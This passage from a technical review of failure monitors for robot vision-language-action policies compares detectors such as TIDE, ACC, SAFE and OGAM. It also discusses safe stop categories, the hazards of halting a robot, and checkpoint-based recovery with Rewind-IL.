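TIDE missed half of the failures in towel folding. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 50 demonstrations were too few for this task, so the policy's predictions were inconsistent even when it succeeded. Inconsistent successes raise the threshold, which makes failures harder to detect. The other policies also learned from 50 demonstrations, but a towel can take many more shapes than a cup or a drawer, so 50 examples probably cover them less well. TIDE is likely to be weakest on policies whose demonstrations cover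 the task poorly, and these policies also need monitoring the most.

With a flow-matching policy, TIDE averaged 0.99 over three tasks, compared with 0.96 for random network distillation (RND) and 0.91 for FAIL-Detect. The entire gap between TIDE and RND comes from Toolbox and Knife, where RND raised false alarms in 17% of successful rollouts, probably two out of 12. Zheng and colleagues describe this policy as deterministic, so the result doesn't show how TIDE would perform with a policy that samples different routes.

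TIDE's perfect detection scores are based on few failures. The rates printed for Cup and Box are consistent with a test that had four failures, all of which TIDE caught. A detector with a true detection rate of only 40% would catch four out of four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the 95% confidence interval for that task has a lower end of about 40%. The five tasks with perfect detection give stronger evidence together, since they appear to have had about 28 failures in total. If TIDE's true detection rate were the same in all five, the lower end of the interval would be near 88%.

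### Choosing α

The current version also shows that the results depend heavily on α. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.51, barely above chance, at the loosest setting to 0.95 at α = 0.001.

False alarms can explain nearly all of the low figure. If α = 0.05, for example, a 600-frame success would have an average of 30 frames above the threshold, so almost every rollout would probably trigger an alarm. The monitor would then detect all failures, but its true negative rate would be near zero and its balanced accuracy about 0.5. The score may still separate failures from successes well, but balanced accuracy can't reflect that when the threshold is this low.

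Balanced accuracy includes the detection rate, which can only be computed from rollouts labelled as failures. If a researcher picks the α with the highest balanced accuracy, the monitor depends on failure data, even though the threshold comes from successes. If the researcher also reports the final result on the same rollouts, that result will be somewhat too favourable. Choosing α before seeing the test rollouts, and then varying it only to see how sensitive the monitor is to that choice, would avoid both problems.

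The bias is probably modest, since Zheng and colleagues used the same value of α for every task. An engineer could also have found a reasonable value without failures, by lowering α until new successful rollouts rarely set off an alarm. But the engineer wouldn't know when to stop, because raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms on successful rollouts, and counting the failures it misses requires failed rollouts.

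### How fair the comparison was

All the detectors used α = 0.001, a value at which TIDE does well. Another score may have longer or shorter runs of high values, and could need a different α to best balance detections and false alarms. A fairer test would have compared the detectors at the same measured false-alarm rate, or tuned each one in the same way on separate rollouts.

The FAIL-Detect baseline used a random-network score (RND) instead of logpZO, the most dependable score in Xu and colleagues' tests. RND was nearly as good in their simulations, but logpZO was clearly better on the physical arm that Park and colleagues tested. TIDE's lead of 0.17 might therefore have been smaller against a version of FAIL-Detect that used logpZO.

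Zheng and colleagues also use RND on the policy's internal features as a stand-in for FIPER. This leaves out FIPER's second check, which relies on sampled plans and so can't be run on ACT. The comparison is reasonable for someone who has to monitor an ACT policy, but it doesn't show that TIDE would beat the complete FIPER on a policy that can sample plans.

The first version also gives the wrong average balanced accuracy for RND with ACT. It prints 0.59, but the six task results above that figure average 0.81. The printed average almost matches the one for a clustering method in the next column, so it may be a copying mistake. Based on the task results, TIDE's lead over RND was 0.14, not the 0.36 stated in the text. RND was still erratic, with false alarms in 93% of successful rollouts in Pencil and Notebook.

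### When the alarm comes

Detection rates can make a monitor look better than it is when failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, because a longer rollout gives more chances for an alarm. Li and colleagues measured this effect in 500 simulated rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT, 51 of which failed. When they scored each rollout only by how many times the policy had replanned, the failed rollout scored higher in 99.9% of pairs of one failed and one successful rollout, because failures usually continue to the time limit.

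Most of TIDE's detections can't be explained by failed runs lasting longer and so having more chances to trigger a false alarm. If 2% of successful runs trigger one, failed runs three times as long would do so by chance only about 6% of the time. But a high detection rate doesn't measure how quickly the alarm comes. For example, it could come as a cup slips, or ten seconds later, when the arm is already reaching for a tray.

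Li and colleagues removed the effect of length by scoring only the first five replans of every rollout. The consistency signal they tested then ranked failures above successes in 52% of pairs, no better than chance, and became informative only from about the eighth replan. Their signal was cruder than TIDE because OpenVLA-OFT finishes each chunk before predicting the next, so they compared the last executed action with the first new one. The failures may also have begun after the fifth replan, in which case no change of plan could have revealed them that early.

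## Consistency signals in vision-language-action models

TIDE measures the absolute size of a change of plan, but a 5 mm change matters more when a gripper is stacking small blocks than when the arm is swinging across the table. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a consistency signal that accounts for this difference and tests it on two vision-language-action models (VLAs), together with a second score computed from the model's internal features. Like TIDE, the signal needs only one action chunk per prediction, which is a bigger advantage with large models like these.

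### Dividing the mismatch by the motion

Seligmann and colleagues call their signal action chunk consistency (ACC). It uses only the gripper's planned position in three directions, and ignores rotation and the fingers. For each direction d, the monitor averages the absolute difference between the old and new plans over the time steps they share, then divides by v_d. ACC is the mean over the three directions:

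ACC = mean over d of (mean |old plan − new plan| / v_d)

v_d = max(highest − lowest position in the new plan, v_min)

v_d is the range of positions in the new plan over the shared steps. The paper calls it the average velocity, and it is a proxy for speed because the number of steps is fixed. The minimum v_min keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot is nearly still.

In this invented example, the plans differ by 5 mm in one direction at every shared step, and v_min is 10 mm.

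| Motion | Planned range | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging across the table | 200 mm | 200 mm | 0.025 |
| Lowering a block into place | 20 mm | 20 mm | 0.25 |
| Holding almost still | 1 mm | 10 mm | 0.5 |

The same mismatch scores ten times higher in the slow placement than in the fast swing. Without the minimum, the last score would be 5, and small sensor errors could trigger an alarm in a robot that had finished its task and was waiting.

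Fast motion lowers the score only in the direction of travel. If the arm swings 200 mm sideways at a constant height and the plans differ by 5 mm in each of the three directions, the scores are 0.025, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.34. This may be useful because an unplanned change of height during a fast swing could cause a collision.

A successful robot also changes its plan now and then, so the monitor smooths the score:

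smoothed ACC = 0.9 × previous smoothed ACC + 0.1 × new ACC.

If the score jumps from 0 to 0.5 for one prediction, the smoothed value rises only to 0.05. If the score stays at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.25, ACC raises an alarm at the seventh prediction. This is slower than TIDE, which can raise an alarm after a single frame, but the smoothing helps ACC avoid alarms on harmless jumps.

Seligmann and colleagues chose the smoothing and v_min by trying several values on one physical task and one group of simulated tasks. They probably used failed rollouts to do this.

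### A score from the policy's internal features

The second score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), measures how unusual the policy's internal state is. Just before its final layer, the policy represents each action in the chunk as a list of 1,024 numbers, called features. After training, a program runs the training data through the policy once. For each position in the chunk, it records the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. At run time, the monitor computes

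(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for the current features f at each position, and LLMD is the highest result.

If the features vary independently, this formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's normal variance and adds up the results. A deviation of 5 contributes 25 if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

Both VLAs in the study use flow matching, so their features depend on the random noise from which they generate an action chunk. The monitor computes the features from the same noise sample every time, so that scores differ only when the observations do. The logpZO and random-network scores from FAIL-Detect and FIPER worked about as well on average when given the same features, but each required training another network.

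The monitor raises an alarm if either ACC or LLMD exceeds its threshold. Computing both scores increased prediction time from 136 to 139 milliseconds with one VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds with the other.

### Combining accuracy with detection time

Seligmann and colleagues report two measures that don't depend on a particular threshold. The first, AUCPR, is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. A perfect detector has an AUCPR of 1, and a random one has an AUCPR of roughly the policy's failure rate.

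The second measure, AUCPDT, also accounts for timing. For each failed rollout, the penalised detection time is the fraction of the rollout that has passed at the first alarm, or 1 if the monitor misses the failure. If a monitor detects one failure at 0.2, another at 0.5 and misses a third, the average is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.57. Lowering the alarm threshold produces earlier alarms but more false ones. AUCPDT is the area under the curve of average detection time against precision, so lower is better.

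The area covers only precision levels above the policy's failure rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm already achieves that precision. The worst possible AUCPDT therefore equals the policy's success rate. On a task where the policy succeeds in 21% of attempts, even a useless monitor gets 0.21, so comparing AUCPDT across tasks can be misleading.

### Results on two policies

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 (3.6 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion). They trained each model on six physical tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. In Blocks, for example, the robot stacks one small block on another; in Cups, it puts any cup into a larger one; and in Mixer, it puts the cup of a named colour into a toy mixer. They ran 62 to 235 test rollouts per task and policy, about 1,200 in total, and more than a third used unfamiliar setups. For the simulated tests, they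 used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that adds disturbances to existing tasks, and ran about 2,300 to 2,500 rollouts in each of four task groups.

The table gives AUCPR, then AUCPDT, averaged over the tasks or groups. Action-chunk entropy (ACE), a part of FIPER, measures how scattered the sampled plans are.

| Test | ACC | LLMD | Both | STAC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, X-VLA | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.22 |
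| Physical, π0.5 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
| Simulated, X-VLA | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.20 |
| Simulated, π0.5 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.43 |

ACC alone had a slightly higher average AUCPR than ACC combined with LLMD in all four tests, and adding LLMD improved average AUCPDT only with X-VLA. These averages support a narrower claim than Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that only the combination works well across tasks. LLMD did help with particular kinds of failure, such as a policy that endlessly repeats the same failed attempt, while ACC was better at catching jerky motion.

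Dividing by the motion made a large difference in only one of the four tests, X-VLA in simulation, where it raised ACC's average AUCPR from 0.87 to 0.96. The gain was 0.02 to 0.03 with π0.5, and there was no gain with X-VLA on the physical robot.

STAC was nearly perfect with X-VLA in simulation but had the worst possible AUCPDT in five of the six physical tasks. Every physical rollout ran to the time limit, even after a success, so a monitor couldn't benefit from failed rollouts being longer than successful ones. If the simulated rollouts stopped at success, that difference in length could explain part of STAC's result in simulation.

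Performance with actual thresholds was less consistent. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful rollouts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On the physical tasks, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 33% (Mixer with π0.5) to 100% (Kitchen with X-VLA). In Drawer with π0.5, it detected 69% of failures but raised false alarms in 33% of successes. With two thresholds at 5% each, that rate should average at most 10%. In Kitchen with π0.5, LLMD alone detected only 1% of failures. Seligmann and colleagues attribute such low rates to outliers among the 20 calibration rollouts.

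### When the signal becomes available

ACC cannot be computed at the first prediction of a rollout because there is no earlier plan to compare with. Li and colleagues, whose simulated rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT were mentioned in the discussion of TIDE, measured how soon several such signals become useful. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

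Li and colleagues compared only the rollouts still running at each prediction, so all of them had lasted equally long. From the first prediction to the seventh, the only informative signal was how much the planned actions changed when the researchers reworded the instruction. Its AUROC was about 0.60 to 0.62. Processing four wordings took three times as long as processing one. The consistency signal was still at chance. By about the twelfth prediction, the consistency signal and another signal, obtained by adding random noise to the model's internal activations, had overtaken the rewording signal and reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

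The twelfth prediction is late. In these tests, successful rollouts averaged about 13 predictions and failed ones 28, so a typical success was nearly over before the consistency signal was at its most useful. An alarm at that point could still save more than half of a typical failed rollout, provided the robot hadn't already broken something. (The section on RESCUE examines whether acting on an alarm helps.)

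Li and colleagues call an AUROC of 0.60 a small early signal, and they did not correct their intervals for testing four signals at seven steps. By the later steps, only 85 to 175 of the 500 rollouts remained, and the successes among them were unusually slow. The results come from one model and one altered scene. The study tested a cruder signal than ACC because OpenVLA-OFT's chunks don't overlap, and ACC itself might become informative sooner.

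### Discrete and continuous actions

The original OpenVLA divides the range of each action value into 256 bins and chooses one bin at a time, much as a language model chooses words. π0.5 and X-VLA generate continuous numbers instead. This difference could affect a consistency signal, because a tiny change in the image can switch a discrete model from one option to another. If a model gives 51% probability to moving the gripper left and 49% to moving it right, and the next image reverses those figures, the most likely action changes completely even though each probability has changed by only two percentage points. A model that outputs a single continuous action would usually shift it only slightly, but a continuous policy that samples its plans can still jump between two good routes.

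Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of discrete action patterns, while Diffusion Policy and ACT produce continuous actions. Gupta ran VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy on PushT, and ACT on a task in which one arm passes a cube to another. He then calculated how well several measures of the whole motion, including jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), predicted failure. The table gives the results as AUROC.

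| Measure | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerk was a good sign of failure for the discrete policy but useless for Diffusion Policy, which tended to fail by moving smoothly and then stalling. Reversals of direction predicted failure for all three policies, perhaps because a policy that keeps changing direction makes little progress whatever form its actions take. Speed limits, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in VLA deployment code, predicted failure poorly.

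This evidence bears on ACC only indirectly. Gupta measured executed motion over whole episodes and did not compare overlapping plans, so the length of failed episodes could also have affected the scores. Of the three policies, only one was discrete, none takes text instructions, and ACT had a different task from the other two. Gupta says the pattern remains unverified for OpenVLA and π0. Seligmann and colleagues tested only continuous policies, so ACC's performance with a discrete VLA is unknown. ACC can't run on the original OpenVLA because that model predicts single actions.

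### What SAFE gains from failure labels

SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) records a VLA's internal features during rollouts labelled as successes or failures, then trains a small network to predict from those features whether a rollout will fail. LLMD also uses internal features, but it treats any large departure from the training data as suspicious, whereas SAFE can learn which departures tend to end in failure.

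In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE and STAC on the same 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. The simpler version of SAFE reached an AUROC of 0.93, while STAC's was 0.48, about chance. When they trained SAFE on three tasks and tested it on three others, it still reached 0.90.

Failure labels seemed to matter most on new tasks. The logpZO score, which uses the same internal features as SAFE but learns only from successful examples, reached 0.90 when its training included all the tasks, which was close to SAFE's result. It dropped to 0.63 on unseen tasks.

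These results strongly favour SAFE over STAC, but they don't show that SAFE would beat ACC, which Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test. Seligmann and colleagues did not test SAFE, but in their tests with π0.5, ACC had a higher average AUCPR than STAC both in simulation and on the physical robot.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, applied SAFE and STAC to the same recordings of a physical robot running π0.5. SAFE had higher balanced accuracy than STAC for folding cloth (0.69 vs 0.61), stacking plates (0.89 vs 0.72) and picking up cubes (0.68 vs 0.55). In simulation, STAC often raised its first alarm earlier, but its balanced accuracy with π0.5 was only 0.55, so it hardly distinguished failures from successes. This paper and the one by Bhardwaj and colleagues both propose their own monitors, so neither team had a reason to favour SAFE or STAC.

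SAFE also adds almost no computing time, because the policy has already produced the features it uses. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, a prediction by π0.5 took 67 milliseconds with or without SAFE, and 224 milliseconds with STAC. ACC's low computing time is therefore a reason to choose it over STAC, but not over SAFE.

The main drawback of SAFE is that it needs many failed rollouts for training. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on 300 successful and 300 failed rollouts. If a policy fails in one attempt out of ten, collecting 300 failures would take about 3,000 attempts. An engineer who retrains the policy may also have to retrain SAFE, because the policy's internal features will have changed. ACC would need only a new threshold from successful runs. ACC is therefore more practical for a new robot with few recorded failures, while SAFE looks better for a large fleet that already has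 labelled failures.

### Consistent but wrong

ACC and LLMD can both miss a policy that confidently does the wrong thing. In Mixer, the robot might be told to pick up the yellow cup but smoothly pick up the purple one. Successive plans agree, and both cups appear in the training data, so neither score is likely to rise much. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions and confident stopping among the failures their monitor can miss.

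Li and colleagues found that this kind of error can be very common. They tested OpenVLA-OFT in scenes from LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, but gave it the instruction for a different object. In 96% of rollouts, it still fetched the item named in the scene's original instruction. If a user asked for ketchup in a scene arranged for soup, the robot would probably fetch the soup, moving as smoothly as in a successful run.

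SAFE might detect such errors if its training data included them with the right labels. But if the policy largely ignores the instruction, its internal features may barely differ between the right instruction and the wrong one. A monitor that compares the instruction with the video, such as the vision-language model that Sentinel uses to detect failures to make progress, has the information to detect the mismatch. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding such a monitor to their system.

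## What halting the robot achieves

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot and leave the next step to a person. In a simulator, this only requires ending the rollout. Stopping a physical robot requires bringing a moving machine to rest and keeping it there, and the method used can itself cause damage.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table follows the descriptions in *Stop Categories*, from the documentation of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

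| Category | How the arm comes to rest | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately and the brakes stop the joints | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control | Off once the arm is still |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control | On, holding the arm in position |

A category 0 stop is the most drastic. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. Doosan, another manufacturer, says its joint brakes are meant to hold a pose when power is lost, and that using them to slow the arm can wear them out. A category 0 stop makes sense when the control system may be faulty, but a controlled stop is usually better when a learned policy is drifting and the motors and their controller still work.

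The categories also differ in what it takes to resume. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* notes that after a category 0 or 1 stop, someone has to restart the arm once the danger is gone. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a program could move the arm again immediately.

The current safety standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, refers to IEC 60204-1 and distinguishes emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically with a red button, while a safety device such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes the normal stop as one for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, that should not accidentally release the load. The companion standard for complete installations sets a default reliability level for each safety function, with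 a higher level for protective stops than for emergency stops. A learned monitor that misses one failure in ten can request a stop but can't replace a light curtain.

The ISO standard covers workplaces that exclude the public. It does not apply to household, medical or service robots, or to the hazards of robots moving on mobile platforms. It therefore excludes many of the places where people hope to use learned policies.

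### When stopping does harm

Suppose the arm in Cup and Box is carrying a full cup at 0.5 m/s when the monitor raises an alarm. If the arm brakes at 3 m/s², it stops within about 4 cm. While it slows down, the water surface tilts, and the water on one side of the cup rises by roughly

rise = radius × braking / gravity.

Braking at 3 m/s² makes the liquid in a cup with a radius of 4 cm rise by 4 × 3 / 9.8, or 1.2 cm, at one side, so the cup will spill if it is filled closer to the brim than that. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the rise to 0.4 cm, but the arm then travels 12.5 cm before it stops, which may be too far if the alarm was about an obstacle. Cutting the power could be worse, because some grippers need power to keep their grip. After a category 2 stop, the gripper still holds the cup, but the arm has to stay still with the full cup until someone takes it.

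Stopping an arm that is pressing on something holds the arm in place, so it keeps pressing. If the gripper has squashed a carton by 2 mm, and each millimetre takes 10 newtons, it goes on pressing with about 20 newtons whether motors or brakes hold the arm. The force drops only when the arm moves back. The same applies to a trapped hand. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a person from contact that clamps a body part so that it can't move away. If a hand is clamped, stopping the arm keeps the force from growing but doesn't free the hand.

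A robot can also fall if it loses the power or pressure holding it up. OSHA, the US regulator for workplace safety, warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a leak causes a loss of pressure. Legged robots constantly face this risk because they need their motors to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a guide for programmers of the four-legged robot Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop. The company recommends a gentler setting, described in its *E-Stop Service*, in which the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off.

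A robot needs time and a suitable patch of floor to sit down, and it may have neither halfway up a staircase. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of the company's four-legged robot to allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. An IEEE (2025) report on standards for humanoid robots found that most existing robot standards assume machines are fixed in place or stable without active control. ISO has a draft standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could lose their balance without power.

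### OGAM: stopping when attention strays

A stop can only prevent what hasn't happened yet, so its value depends on how early the alarm comes. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OGAM* for a monitor designed to end failing VLA rollouts early. The monitor tracks which objects the policy attends to. A VLA's attention weights determine how much each patch of the camera image contributes to the computation, and OGAM gives more weight to the patches that most influence the predicted action. It then adds up the attention on each of four things: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. If the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and attention drifts to the stove, the robot may be about to do the wrong task.

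The monitor compares how these four values change during a rollout with a recording of a successful one. It uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in one sequence to several in the other, so a slow grasp still lines up with a fast one. The monitor computes two scores, the first for how far the rollout has departed from the recording so far and the second for whether the whole recorded sequence has appeared yet. A robot that stalls during its first movement may never depart from the recording, but the second score can reveal the stall because the robot never completes the sequence.

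OGAM stops the robot when either score stays above its limit for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds of a rollout, when attention is still settling, so the earliest possible stop is at five seconds.

Darwish and colleagues tested this on recorded simulator rollouts of ten kitchen tasks with a time limit of 20 seconds. They reworded each task's instruction in 13 ways, for a total of 130 rollouts per policy, and worked out afterwards when the monitor would have stopped each rollout.

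| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped by mistake | Median stop | Failing-run time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s | 41% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s | 41% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s | 72% |

With π0.5, the median stop came at the earliest moment the rule allows. But π0.5 failed only 11 times, and a monitor with a true detection rate of 76% would catch all 11 failures about 5% of the time. With the other three policies, the typical stop came about halfway through the time limit, by which time the robot could already have knocked something over.

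The false-stop rates, which had a target of 5%, are less informative than they look because the successful rollouts that tested the monitor also set its limits. To score each success, Darwish and colleagues recalculated the limits from all the others. If leaving one rollout out doesn't change the others' scores, this procedure must produce 3, 5, 5 and 5 false stops for the four policies, whatever the monitor measures. The actual counts were 3, 5, 3 and 5. Darwish and colleagues therefore claim no bound on false stops for new rollouts. A variant that kept a third of the successes separate does give the usual conformal guarantee if the rollouts are exchangeable, but average detection fell to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and 84% for UniVLA.

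In most of the failures OGAM didn't detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it. If a gripper closes just beside the bowl, the attention pattern can look much like that of a successful grasp. A signal based on the planned actions might detect these failures better. Applying the same time warping to the actions instead of the attention caught every UniVLA failure, but only 72% of OpenVLA's.

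### ActFovea: slowing down before stopping

*Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, argues that humanoid robots should slow down, reroute or pause where that is enough, instead of defaulting to an emergency stop. NVIDIA describes a commercial safety system that can send a robot either a stop signal or a change of speed. If images from the system's external cameras are unlike the training data, for instance because the lights have dimmed, the system switches the robot's own safety functions back on until conditions recover.

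Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a program for VLAs that checks whether the camera images, the robot's measured position and its recent actions are consistent. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, for example, the camera may be sending old frames. Depending on the problem, the program can slow the planned motion, execute fewer steps before the policy replans, make a limited corrective movement, or hold the robot still.

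A check on the images and a check on the planned actions can each impose a speed factor and a maximum number of steps. The program multiplies the speed factors and uses the smaller number of steps. Suppose a policy plans ten steps of 10 mm each. If one check allows six steps at half speed and the other allows four steps at 80% speed, the robot moves 4 mm per step for four steps. It covers 16 mm instead of 100 mm before the policy receives new images.

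During a hold, the gripper keeps its last command, so an arm carrying a cup doesn't let go of it. The program may also have the arm make one small reverse movement before holding, which could relieve some pressure if the arm was pushing against something.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with π0 on 40 simulated tasks and ran 2,000 rollouts for each combination of method and disturbance. The disturbances were a gradual drift added to the planned actions, images delayed by three frames, and a checker pattern laid over part of the image. The table gives success rates in percent.

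| Method | No disturbance | Pattern on images | Delayed images | Action drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 93.0 | 49.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Always executing fewer steps | 91.7 | 32.4 | 70.7 | 89.9 |
| Holding while images are old or repeated | 93.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 84.9 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 90.1 |

Executing fewer steps worked almost as well as the full system against action drift, but it worsened results with delayed or obscured images because the policy then used bad images more often. A robot that waited for fresh images never finished when every image was late. The large gain in the last column came mainly from repairing the image before the policy used it, and without the repaired alternatives, success fell to 16%. These results support matching the response to the fault more than slowing down in general. They also concern faults that the researchers introduced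 and designed the system to handle, not a policy that drifts through its own errors.

In another test, the cameras kept sending the same frame until the rollout ended. In all 2,000 rollouts, ActFovea brought the robot to a safe failure, meaning that the robot stopped and held still within set limits on time and movement. After the program detected the fault, the robot took an average of two more small steps, compared with 259 in a version that couldn't hold. No rollout completed its task, whereas the policy alone succeeded in 3%. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions, and a stationary robot can be in somebody's way.

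### The case for halting, and its limit

The first reason to stop the robot completely is that stopping assumes little, whereas any attempt to recover assumes that the robot can return to a state from which the policy can succeed. If a cup of water has spilled, moving the arm back leaves the water on the table, and a camera that sends old frames can't show whether the arm's path is clear. Yu and colleagues warn that treating every anomaly as recoverable can leave a policy in control after it has lost reliable information about the scene.

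Halting also limits the damage a failing policy can do. When Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions, it created unrequested hazards in 13 of the rollouts. It tipped over a wine bottle three times, dropped a bowl from a height and squeezed a pack of cream cheese between a plate and the stove. Stopping the robot before the gripper reached the bottle would have prevented the bottle from tipping over.

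Advocates of halting also value it because it brings in a person, who can notice things no monitor measures, such as a cracked cup or water near a power socket. In another of those rollouts, OpenVLA responded to "put the rack in the stove" by turning the stove on and leaving it on. Stopping the arm then would have left the stove on, but a person called by the alarm could have turned it off. This benefit depends on someone being close enough to respond.

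Stopping the robot doesn't complete the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 63 of the 130 rollouts with reworded instructions. OGAM would have stopped three of those, lowering the success rate from 48% to 46%. (The section on RESCUE considers how much such false stops matter.) In total, 61 rollouts would have ended with the robot halted partway through. The time saved on failures is useful only if someone resets the scene or gives the robot other work.

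Even a reset may not be enough. These simulated rollouts were deterministic and started from fixed positions, so repeating one would presumably have led to the same failure unless someone rephrased the instruction. Physical attempts vary more, so a second try has a better chance, but the arm and the objects first have to be back in a state the policy can handle. A person can arrange that by hand, or the robot can do part of the work by returning to a stored checkpoint.

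## Rewind-IL: returning the robot to a stored checkpoint

When TIDE raises an alarm, Rewind-IL moves the robot back to a checkpoint, an intermediate state of the task from which it can try again. Zheng and colleagues call this "state respawning." The arms return to their joint positions at the checkpoint, the program clears the policy's stored plans, and the policy starts again from new camera images. The procedure requires no retraining and no examples of failure or recovery.

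### Choosing checkpoints from demonstrations

During preparation, a program gives a VLM, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a short video of each demonstration used to train the policy. The VLM returns a fixed number of moments, in order, from which the robot could sensibly resume, such as just after a grasp closes or between two subtasks. For Cup and Box, these might be when the gripper has closed on the cup, when it has released the cup into the tray, and when the grippers hold the tray.

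The program then runs the trained policy on each chosen frame and averages the encoder's features into one list of numbers per frame. With 50 demonstrations, there are 50 lists for the moment when the gripper has closed on the cup. Rewind-IL keeps the most typical one as a template.

To find it, the program compresses the lists, keeping 95% of their variance, and estimates how densely they cluster around each one:

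density(f) ∝ Σ exp(−‖f − f_i‖² / 2h²)

The sum runs over all the demonstrations, so f has a high density if many of the other lists f_i are close to it. The program computes the distance scale h from the spread of the lists and the number of demonstrations.

Suppose each list is a single number and there are five demonstrations. In three, the person grips the cup from the left, giving 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In the other two, the grip is from the right, giving 4.9 and 5.1. The mean is 2.66, which corresponds to neither grip. The density is highest among the three grips from the left, so the template is one of those.

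### One rollout, from checkpoint to alarm

While the robot works, the program compares the policy's current features f with each template t using cosine similarity:

similarity = (f · t) / (‖f‖ ‖t‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and decreases as their directions differ more. For each checkpoint, the program records the highest similarity so far and the action the robot executed at that moment. If the similarity does not exceed this value for a set number of steps, the program treats the checkpoint as passed.

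Rewind-IL records the action from the current rollout rather than from the demonstration, so if the cup stood 5 cm further left than in the template, the arm returns to where it gripped the cup in this rollout. An ACT action is a set of target joint positions, so one stored action specifies the pose.

In this invented rollout, a checkpoint counts as passed after half a second without a new record.

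| Time | What happens | Similarity to "cup gripped" | Similarity to "cup in tray" | Similarity to "tray gripped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Gripper approaches the cup | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 4 s | Gripper closes on the cup | **0.97** | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 7 s | Gripper releases the cup into the tray | 0.68 | **0.96** | 0.71 |
| 9 s | One gripper closes just outside the tray's rim | 0.51 | 0.80 | **0.86** |

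Suppose the plan changes abruptly after the missed grip and TIDE raises an alarm at 9.1 seconds. The robot has passed the first two checkpoints. The third set its record only 0.1 seconds ago, so it doesn't count as passed yet. The program picks the passed checkpoint with the latest record, "cup in tray", and returns the arms to the positions they held at 7 seconds.

The program then clears the stored chunks. Temporal ensembling gives the oldest predictions the most weight, so without this step, the first commands after the return would come mainly from plans made before the failure. The policy then predicts a new chunk from the current images and tries to grip the tray again. The program keeps its checkpoint records, so it can respond to another failure in the same way.

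All this monitoring takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step, because the VLM did its work in advance.

A late alarm could make the program return the robot to the wrong checkpoint. If TIDE raised the alarm at 10 seconds and the similarity to "tray gripped" had been falling since 9 seconds, the program would treat that checkpoint as passed, although the robot never gripped the tray, and would return the arms to the missed grip. The formulas in the paper's first version set no minimum similarity that would prevent this.

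### When a disturbance undoes progress

A disturbance can undo a subtask that the robot has already completed. For example, if somebody takes the cup out of the tray and puts it back where it started, the "cup in tray" checkpoint is too far ahead, and the robot needs to return to an earlier one.

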